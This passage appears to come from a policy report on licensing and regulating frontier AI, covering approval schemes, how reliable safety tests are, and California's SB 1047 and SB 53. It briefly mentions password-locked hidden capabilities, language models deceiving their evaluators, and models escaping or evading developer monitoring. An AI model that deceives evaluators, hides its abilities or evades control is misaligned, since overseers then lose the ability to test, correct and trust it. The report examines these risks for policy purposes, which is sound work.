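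Training takes several months, and the agency checks Heron's progress against the predictions. The board could order a pause if Heron matched the best existing models a third of the way through and was likely to improve much more. Meanwhile the two sides write the two documents on which approval will depend. The certification basis lists every requirement Heron must meet before release, and the other document describes the experiments that will show whether Heron meets them.

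In aviation, such requirements are specific. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. If Heron learned during training to browse the internet on its own, the agency might add a condition that it obey the instructions websites give to automated visitors.

After training, the company runs the experiments and tries to provoke Heron's worst behavior. For the more abstract requirements, it must also write an argument connecting the evidence to the conclusion. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a secret sample of the experiments, and may add private tests. If Heron fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, or change the model and repeat many of the tests. It can also ask to release Heron in a narrower setting where the requirement doesn't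 apply.

If the board approves, it issues a card that lists the permitted uses, and all other uses are illegal. The company then has to keep testing Heron as people find new ways to get more capability out of it, report harmful incidents, and let inspectors in. The agency can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

This scheme answers several questions the framework left open. The default is prohibition at both stages. The regulator can refuse before the company has paid for training, which by 2024 cost more than $100 million for the most capable models. A narrower release is less reassuring for catastrophic risks than for most others. It makes sense to let engineers use a biased model while keeping it from the public, but a model that might escape or be stolen by a foreign government is dangerous even inside the company, so the narrower certificate would have to require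 strict security.

But *Certified Safe* does not contain the requirements, and according to a footnote, a sufficient list would probably be longer than the whole report. The agency and the company would write most of Heron's list together during training, and their agreement on the final list would imply that a model meeting it was ready for release. The scheme includes a suggestion to ask for public comment on the requirements. Still, the agency and the company would decide how much risk is acceptable mostly through technical negotiation, and their decision would never appear as a single statement that voters could accept or reject.

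### Would approval work for AI?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, studied approval regulation long before anyone proposed it for AI. In 2024, he and Carson Ezell analyzed how well it would suit frontier models, and *Certified Safe* draws on their work for arguments both for and against the approach.

Companies that need repeated approvals have a financial reason to be honest with the regulator. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next application. AI developers are in a similar position, since competitors overtake each frontier model within a year or so. *Certified Safe* concludes that only extraordinary circumstances would lead a company to cheat. But it also describes such circumstances, saying that companies would be most tempted to use an uncertified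 model secretly in-house when immensely valuable AI seemed close. A company that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead would have little reason to worry about later applications. The danger to everyone else would probably also be greatest at that point.

Carpenter and Ezell's main concern is that approval works best with "large samples and well-defined risks". A drug company gives a compound to thousands of patients and counts how many get ill, and the FDA can compare the result with decades of records. Frontier AI has no comparable history. *Certified Safe* replies that secure test environments could supply many observations quickly. That is plausible for common failures, such as giving a user harmful instructions, but less so for a disaster that depends on how millions of people, other software and hostile governments behave after release.

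They also raise what they call the Lucretius problem, in which regulators set standards on the assumption that nothing much worse than past accidents can happen. They suggest public comment and commissioned studies of new risks as remedies. These might help a little, but people who respond to a consultation can make the same mistake.

Applicants might also falsify their evidence. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. An AI developer could do something similar, because researchers have shown that developers can hide a model's abilities from anyone who doesn't enter a password. Secret repeat tests and protection for whistleblowers would make this harder. A Volkswagen employee told regulators about the devices, defying instructions from supervisors.

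Guha and colleagues are more skeptical of licensing as a whole. One of their objections is that it is hard to write a standard that does not depend on how people will use the model. The certification scheme addresses this by setting requirements for each setting, so a public chatbot and an internal research tool must meet different ones. This only partly answers the objection, since the public will use a chatbot in ways that nobody anticipated.

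They also doubt that the government could set up such a system in time. In their summary for Stanford HAI, they write that a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and testing standards would take "months, if not years to establish". Supporters can reply that this is a reason to start early, and that the agency would have few applications to examine because few companies train frontier models. The agency would still need people who understood those applications. For comparison, the FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other experts. Only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government.

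Another objection is that licensing would burden smaller organizations most, hold back useful safety research and concentrate power in a few rich companies. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for small applicants. *Certified Safe* rates the problem as "shallow", meaning fairly easy to solve, because the compute threshold would exempt small companies. But it rates the decay of that threshold as "deep", meaning that approval will not succeed without much more work on it. It cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the capabilities of a 10^26-operation system would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If that is roughly right, the agency would have to either let small companies build dangerous models without a license or lower the threshold until it covered them, which would bring back the burden the exemption was meant to remove.

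Finally, Guha and colleagues argue that licensing AI models may do less good than controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials. In 2023, students without scientific training in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, which alarmed many people. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. Anderljung and colleagues accept much of this argument. They would call a capability dangerous only if the model significantly increased the risk over what people could already do without it, and they want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The comparison with Wikipedia was a fair criticism of alarm about 2023 chatbots, but a regulator would have to repeat it for each new generation of models.

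Guha and colleagues favor incident reports and outside audits under government oversight instead of a license. These would let officials learn about the risks without a large new staff. The approach is sensible for most harms, but it works for a catastrophe only if smaller accidents or near-misses come first.

### What a passed test would prove

All of these schemes depend on tests that separate models safe enough to release from those that are not. To see how good the tests would have to be, take some invented figures. Suppose 1 in 20 frontier models would cause a catastrophe if released. Suppose also that the tests catch 95 percent of those models and pass every safe one. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is then:

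(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.0026

That is about 1 in 380, which is a great improvement on 1 in 20 but still far from one in a million. To get from 1 in 20 to one in a million, the tests could miss only about 1 dangerous model in 50,000. Nobody could confirm that the tests were this good, because that would take tens of thousands of models already known to be dangerous.

*Certified Safe* describes a proposal in which the regulator and the company assign a probability to each claim in the safety argument and then combine the probabilities. The paper's example is a 99.7 percent chance that a model does not show racist behavior when making decisions. If an argument needed five claims at that level, and errors in them were independent, the chance that at least one was false would be about 1.5 percent. That might be acceptable for many purposes, but it would be far too high for the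 claim that a model will not help to kill everyone.

Other regulators do work with very small numbers. For commercial space launches, the FAA requires that the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast not exceed 0.0001. Casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths, so the comparison is rough, but for a release that would kill either all 8 billion people or nobody, the same limit would allow a probability of:

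0.0001 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000000000000125

This is about one in 80 trillion. The imaginary release from the start of this reference, with its one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, would exceed the limit by a factor of 80 million. Rocket engineers can calculate their figure because they know how debris falls and where people live. *Certified Safe* calls it hardly reasonable to expect such precision for AI. It mentions the alternative of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, provided the risk is already below a clearly unacceptable level. But someone would have to set that level, and an inspector would need a way to tell whether a model was below it.

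The tests were weak when researchers designed these schemes. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues described evaluation methods as in the early stages of development. Testers mostly chose a bad behavior and tried to provoke it with improvised methods. This can prove that a model is dangerous, but testers who fail may not have tried the right thing. A year later *Certified Safe* rated two tasks "deep", writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets them. To explain why the risks are hard to quantify, it cited experiments in which language models deceived the people evaluating them.

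By the summer of 2026 the American government was evaluating models before release under a voluntary arrangement, but there was still no public standard for passing. That July the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes this kind of vetting, complained that no one knew what had made two models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic's Claude Fable was back in public use after a shutdown lasting weeks, and an OpenAI model had come out late, reportedly because the White House asked for a delay. Officials may have had criteria that they kept secret, but then the next developer would not know how to meet them, and the public could not judge whether they were strict enough.

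Some opponents of licensing also want better tests. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) calls for more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models, as an alternative to mandatory approval. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, and Christoph Winter argue for "radical optionality", which means avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the government's ability to act later. Bullock contrasts this with restricting frontier models until developers can prove the models are safe.

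These positions are reasonable if the tests are likely to improve before the models become dangerous enough to need them. If the models become that dangerous first, companies will be free to impose a risk that the government is still learning to measure. A strict license would make companies wait until the tests were good enough. On the evidence so far, that could take a long time, so a legislature that chose a strict license would in effect be choosing a pause.

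## California's SB 1047 and the ban on unreasonable risk

While the Blumenthal–Hawley framework remained a one-page outline, California legislators wrote and passed a complete bill on catastrophic risk from AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Legislature amended it ten times and passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have banned the release of some models without requiring companies to get permission to release the rest. Companies would therefore have needed a way to tell which models were legal, and the bill's test was whether a model's risk was "unreasonable".

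### What the final text required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Before 2027, these were models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power to train. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further, would have taken on the duties of a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the numbers of operations, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which the bill adjusted only for inflation.

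The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- the same toll from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
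- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not specify how many deaths count as mass casualties. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which partly addresses the complaint by Guha and colleagues that chatbots were being blamed for repeating facts available on Wikipedia.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the developer's safeguards, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full one on request.

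A shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded or stolen. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. This was a sensible concession to those developers, but it left a large gap in protection against catastrophic risk, because a stolen or escaped copy is the one people would most want to stop.

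Before releasing the model, the developer would have to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. From 2026, it would also have to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Within 30 days of release, a senior officer would have to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance.

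That statement had to assess the risk that the protocol might not be enough to prevent critical harm even if the company followed it. SB 1047 would have made companies put this residual risk in writing, which is more than the Senate witnesses or the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had asked for. But the developer would not have had to publish the statement, and the attorney general would have received it after the model was in use.

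A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's thresholds, its rules for auditors and its guidance on preventing unreasonable risk. The governor would have appointed five members, including experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The board would not have approved or rejected individual models, and developers would only have had to "consider" the guidance.

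The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the first penalty could not have exceeded $10 million. These penalties applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue, but it did not shield developers from existing claims.

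An injunction, a court order to stop, did not require prior harm. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, notes that California courts grant injunctions only for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He calls this bar "high but reachable". A judge could therefore have stopped a company, but only if the attorney general learned of the danger in time. The attorney general would have had the company's protocol before training started, but would not automatically have seen the test results before release. The missing information might have come from an incident report or from a whistleblower, whom the bill protected from retaliation.

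### What "unreasonable" allowed

The ban covered more than public release. A company could not use a covered model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". It would therefore have applied to a company that kept a dangerous model private and used it for its own research. It would not have forbidden training such a model, despite the risk of theft or escape.

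By banning only "unreasonable" risk, legislators accepted that SB 1047 would have allowed companies to release some models that might cause a catastrophe. If they had banned every model with any chance of causing mass casualties, no developer could have shown that it complied. Most safety law also permits some risk. But the bill did not define "unreasonable", set a numerical limit or specify what a court should weigh against the danger.

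The ban also became narrower between June and the end of August, when "can" was changed to "will". In June it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" critical harm. Testers may be able to show that a model can help design a pathogen, but whether it will contribute to an attack also depends on who gets access, what else they know, and how well the safeguards hold up. The change would therefore have given a company more room to argue that the risk was small.

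Most of the developer's other duties required reasonable care, which Calvin explains as the care a reasonable person would have taken in that situation. A court would have considered the quality of the protocol, whether the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company investigated the risks. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol was not a safe harbor. Read literally, the ban on release was stricter than the duty of care, because a careful developer could still overlook something and release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But courts might well have read the two together and judged both by whether the developer took reasonable care.

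### An illustration: one in 10,000

Suppose that releasing a model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a cyberattack that does $13 billion of damage. These figures are invented. The expected loss is:

0.0001 × $13,000,000,000 = $1,300,000

"Reasonable care" can be read as a cost-benefit test, under which a developer must take a precaution if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. The bill did not prescribe this reading, and a court could have chosen a stricter one. If a model had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $13 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $1.3 million. The test would require a $1 million safeguard that removed the risk completely, but not one that removed only half of it, since that would prevent just $650,000 of expected loss. If the only effective safeguard cost $10 million, the company could legally release the model without it and leave everyone else exposed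 to the full risk.

Not releasing the model is also a precaution, and its cost is whatever the release is worth. If a release were worth $1 billion to the company and its customers, the same arithmetic would allow a chance of disaster as high as 1 in 13. A judge probably wouldn't call that reasonable. Presumably courts would have considered other factors, such as the company collecting much of the benefit while strangers suffered the loss, but the bill didn't specify how.

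Individually reasonable risks also add up. If the industry made 100 releases a year, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years would be nearly 10 percent. SB 1047 judged each developer and each model separately. The agency could have adjusted the compute thresholds in response to a growing total risk, but the bill assigned no one to decide whether that total was acceptable.

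### The developer decides first

In practice, the company's own staff would have estimated how likely and how severe the harm might be and what each safeguard would cost, and decided whether the remaining risk was reasonable. An auditor would have checked the company's compliance, in most cases after release. A court would have considered whether the risk was reasonable only if the attorney general sued, and the attorney general could have sought penalties only after harm or an imminent threat.

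Anthropic (2024), in a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee on July 23, argued that the state should require developers to publish their own safety protocols without prescribing the contents. A developer would be partly liable if a catastrophe happened and a substandard protocol had materially contributed to it. Anthropic wrote that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research" and that the state might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. The company had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

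The company also made a good argument for imposing such a duty on developers, which is notable because it is a developer itself. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, so it should have to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

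This argument gives less support to letting the developer estimate the risk. A company that wants to release a model gains from a low estimate. Comparing its protocol with those of other developers would not necessarily correct this, because a weak protocol would look normal if every company's were weak. A court could still have found the whole industry careless, since the factors were not conclusive, but probably only after a disaster had shown that the industry's estimates were wrong.

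In SB 1047, the Legislature adopted the principle that some risks of mass death are unlawful even if a company is willing to take them. This was an independent public decision that went beyond ratifying companies' own choices. The bill left companies to work out how much risk was allowed for each release, and courts to correct them later.

### When the loss is human extinction

Legislators had extinction in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with an open letter from AI company employees, who warned that loss of control over autonomous systems could end in human extinction. The committee called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger. The bill's definition of critical harm did not mention extinction, but "mass casualties" would include it.

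To see how the cost-benefit method copes, suppose a court valued each life at $10 million. The deaths of 8 billion people would then count as a loss of $80 quadrillion. The expected loss depends on the probability:

| Chance of killing everyone | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| One in a million | $80 billion |
| One in a billion | $80 million |
| One in a trillion | $80,000 |

If the developer estimated the risk at one in a million, it would have to pay for a $50 billion safeguard that removed it, but at one in a trillion, it could refuse to spend $100,000 on one. Nobody can measure which estimate is closer to the truth, so the developer's guess would determine which safeguards it had to pay for, and a record without catastrophes would not show that the guess was right.

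The price is also doubtful. People put an implicit price on small risks when they take a dangerous job for higher pay, but their children and their country would survive them. Multiplying such a price by 8 billion leaves out the loss of everyone who would have lived later. It also treats human extinction as no worse than 8 billion unrelated deaths spread over centuries, though most people would think it much worse. A larger number could be used, but no particular number is obviously correct, and as the number grows, the method becomes a ban on any release with a measurable chance of extinction.

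Courts could not act after an extinction, because no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. The prospect of a lawsuit might still make a company more careful about smaller disasters, and some of that care would also reduce the risk of extinction. The only judicial check aimed at extinction itself would have been an injunction beforehand. To get one, the attorney general would have had to convince a judge that an unprecedented danger was unreasonable, when the company that knew the model best had concluded that it was not.

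### How the bill moved away from licensing

Earlier versions gave the state a larger role. The table compares three stages.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Certify that the model will have no hazardous capability. Otherwise, adopt safeguards and do not train if an unreasonable risk remains. | Adopt a protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. | Adopt a protocol that meets a duty of reasonable care. |
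| Before release | If the model has no such certification, do not release it while an unreasonable risk remains. | Assess the model, do not release it if the risk is unreasonable, and from 2028 get an accredited auditor's certificate. | Assess the model, and do not release it if the risk is unreasonable. |
| What the company files | Certifications under penalty of perjury | Certifications under penalty of perjury | A statement of compliance, up to 30 days after release |
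| State body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, with no division |

The March version relied on a "positive safety determination." According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, a developer could make this determination if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer would make the determination before training and certify it to a new Frontier Model Division, which would also issue safety standards, accredit auditors, review developers' annual certifications and advise the attorney general about possible violations.

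This was tougher than the final bill, but it was not a license either. The division received the certification but could not grant or refuse it, so a company could start training without waiting for a reply. The company certified itself and could be prosecuted if it lied.

Business groups said even this was unworkable. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) called the requirements confusing and infeasible, and later argued that developers could not train a model until they knew it was safe, and could not know that without training it. This overstated the problem, because a developer that could not certify its model could still train it under safeguards unless an unreasonable risk remained. But it was strange to ask companies to certify the abilities of a model that did not yet exist. The Assembly's privacy committee agreed in June and removed the self-certification. Its amendments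 also dropped the explicit ban on training.

The same amendments brought the bill closest to licensing. From 2028, nobody could have released a covered model without a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division. If the auditor never answered, the company would have had to wait. The committee insisted that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime", which was correct in the sense that no public official would have decided whether a particular model could be released. But a state-accredited private auditor would have had much the same power as a licensing officer.

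The final bill had no such certificate. It moved the first audits forward to 2026 but made them annual checks that did not delay a release. The amendments of August 15 also abolished the Frontier Model Division, which critics had called excessive overhead, and limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat. Calvin lists other changes made that day, including the removal of the perjury penalty and the replacement of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Reasonable assurance would have required evidence that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct, which can be good even when there is little evidence about the model.

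Some amendments strengthened the bill. Companies now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, which under earlier versions went only to the division. The amendments also dropped the June version's requirement that the attorney general point to harm or an imminent threat before seeking an injunction.

Many of the August amendments, including the removal of the division, resembled requests that Anthropic had made three weeks earlier. In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original and the version it had wanted. The company had publicly explained its requests, and legislators rejected many of them. Still, a company that the bill would have regulated helped persuade the Legislature to remove the only public agency that would have specialized in regulating it.

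### The votes, the supporters and the opponents

The Senate first passed the bill on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. (Wiener's office announced the last vote as 29 to 9.) Opposition in the Senate had grown between its two votes, even though the bill had become milder.

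The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organization. The state council of the Service Employees International Union supported it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. In the press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Hinton calls the bill a sensible balance and says that the risks require "legislation with real teeth". Wiener described it as a light-touch measure that would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Both descriptions are partly accurate. Leading companies said they already did most of what the bill required, but a company did not face an injunction for breaking a voluntary promise.

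Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said that laws like SB 1047 would "ensure the public can decide how critical technology benefits society". The bill would have let the public read redacted protocols and audit reports. It did not provide for a hearing before a release or a way for citizens to challenge one. The agency had to consider input from stakeholders when it updated its thresholds, and the bill named academics, industry, the open-source community and government entities as stakeholders.

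Anthropic eventually told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It valued the requirement that companies have a safety protocol and be honest about it, because nothing at the time prevented a company from misleading the public about its safety tests. It still worried that the attorney general might overuse injunctions and that auditors would have to judge something as vague as reasonable care. Anthropic thought serious misuse of AI might become possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

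Other large companies were less supportive. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had written to Wiener with concerns, and that Meta thought the bill could make California a bad place to develop AI. OpenAI said that regulation should be left to the federal government and that the bill created legal uncertainty. The company could claim that this was consistent with Sam Altman's request to the Senate for a federal agency fifteen months earlier, but SB 1047 was much weaker than the licensing scheme he had described then. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also thought the bill was premature and duplicated federal work.

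Two California Democrats in Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), made a more detailed case against the amended bill in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly. They argued that the tests and standards it depended on were badly underdeveloped, so the evidence could not support such a restrictive law. They preferred federal controls on physical materials as a way to prevent biological and other weapons. They feared that the bill would push developers to keep their models closed and so strengthen the largest companies. They also thought it would be futile because Californians could download models published in other states.

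Their point about testing is hard to answer, and it applies to every scheme for separating safe models from dangerous ones. But weak tests are also a reason to doubt a company's assurance that its model is safe to release. The point about other states was weaker while so many developers were in California, which by Newsom's count was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### The veto

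In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. His main objection was to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so.

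He was right about a weakness in the bill. The agency could have lowered the number of operations but not the $100 million figure, so a dangerous model would have escaped the law as soon as it could be trained for less. *Certified Safe* projects a fall in training costs that suggests this could have happened within a few years. The Assembly's privacy committee had noted in June that the Legislature might have to change the cost threshold later.

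However, the argument is an odd reason for a veto. If smaller models are dangerous too, the natural remedy is to cover them as well, but the veto left models of every size without these rules. Wiener made a similar complaint in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, saying that the governor faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and that the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

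People who feel protected by a misleading law can stop asking for protection, and Newsom could have replied that having no law is sometimes better for that reason. But he offered no evidence that SB 1047 would have this effect. Its protocols and audit reports might instead have shown the public how much the companies did not know.

Governor Newsom could have made a stronger argument that SB 1047 would create a false sense of security. People might have taken a company's compliance with the bill as a sign that the remaining risk was small or that the state had judged it acceptable. In fact, the company would have made that judgment, and the risk could have been large if reducing it was expensive. The word "unreasonable" would have caused this false sense of security, and extending the bill to smaller models would have spread it.

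Newsom also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. His position is close to the use-by-use approach that IBM recommended to the Senate in 2023, and it has the same weakness when a model is general-purpose.

Finally, Newsom demanded rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked this basis, given the researchers who had helped write it, and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while the text could still be changed. Newsom then convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models. In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which relied on disclosure and dropped the ban on releasing a model that posed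 an unreasonable risk.

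## California's SB 53 and the disclosure laws that followed

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law, which took effect in January 2026, was the first in America written specifically for frontier AI. The experts Newsom had convened after the veto published their final report in June 2025, and Senator Wiener's new bill was meant to put their recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, calls the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047. It requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow those plans, instead of banning unreasonable risk as SB 1047 would have done.

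### Which companies and which disasters

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply to these large developers.

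The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
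- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Risks don't count if they come from information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a similar kind of AI model. Risks from lawful activity of the federal government don't count either, and neither does harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage.

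The figure of 50 improves on SB 1047's undefined "mass casualties", but the new definition is narrower in other ways. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack might not count, because the model would be acting under human supervision. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack. The new definition also excludes deaths a model causes during a lawful federal operation, even if it kills thousands of people.

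The act does not define "material". The imaginary release from the start of this report has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, so its expected toll is 8,000 deaths, 160 times the act's figure of 50. A developer could still decide that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to be material, and it would then have no catastrophic risk to report.

### What companies have to write down

| Document | Who writes it | When | Who sees it |
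|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
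| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services or, for the 24-hour report, another suitable authority |

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its security against theft and the risks of using its models internally. The act sets no minimum for any of them. A company that rarely used outside assessors could presumably comply by describing that practice accurately.

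For smaller frontier developers, the transparency report covers little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can publish the report at the same time as they release the model, so the public may have no chance to object beforehand.

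Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike SB 1047, the act gives the attorney general no right to see the unredacted text on request.

The incident rules have a large gap. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, or to some other harm on a catastrophic scale. By then the thief may have copied the weights many times. Loss of control of a model also counts only after someone is hurt. However, a developer must report a model that deceives it outside a test to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. This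 is the closest the act comes to requiring near-miss reports.

### The developer sets its own limit

No official can use SB 53 to stop a release. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives reports, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, and the attorney general can sue for penalties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions by writing rules, but the final version leaves changes to legislators.

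A large developer must comply with its own framework, so its promises become enforceable. Suppose two companies each find that a new model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. The first has promised in its framework not to release such a model, while the second has promised that senior managers will weigh the finding before they decide. If both release their models, the first has broken the law but the second may have complied fully, even though the danger to everyone else is the same.

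The first company can also get out of its promise by rewriting its framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The public would then learn that the company had weakened its promise, and the embarrassment might deter it. Still, a lawyer for either company would have good reason to keep the promises vague.

SB 53's penalties are small. A violation costs a large developer at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. Under SB 1047, the first penalty could have reached $10 million for a model at that bill's cost threshold. Only the attorney general can sue for the SB 53 penalty, and the section that creates it mentions only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under the act if it doesn't. *California's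 AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

The state sends no inspectors to the companies, so it depends on employees to report problems. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

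These rules offer strong protection, but only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer who found a concealed test result while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. That looks right for most of the duties, though anyone can see whether a company has published a framework at all.

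### Does the law authorize the risk?

Under SB 53, California tolerates catastrophic risk from AI models and requires companies to disclose part of it. The act does not authorize that risk as a license would, because a license lifts a prohibition, and releasing a dangerous model was lawful before the act and remains so. The act also leaves existing duties and remedies in place, so it does not shield companies from liability.

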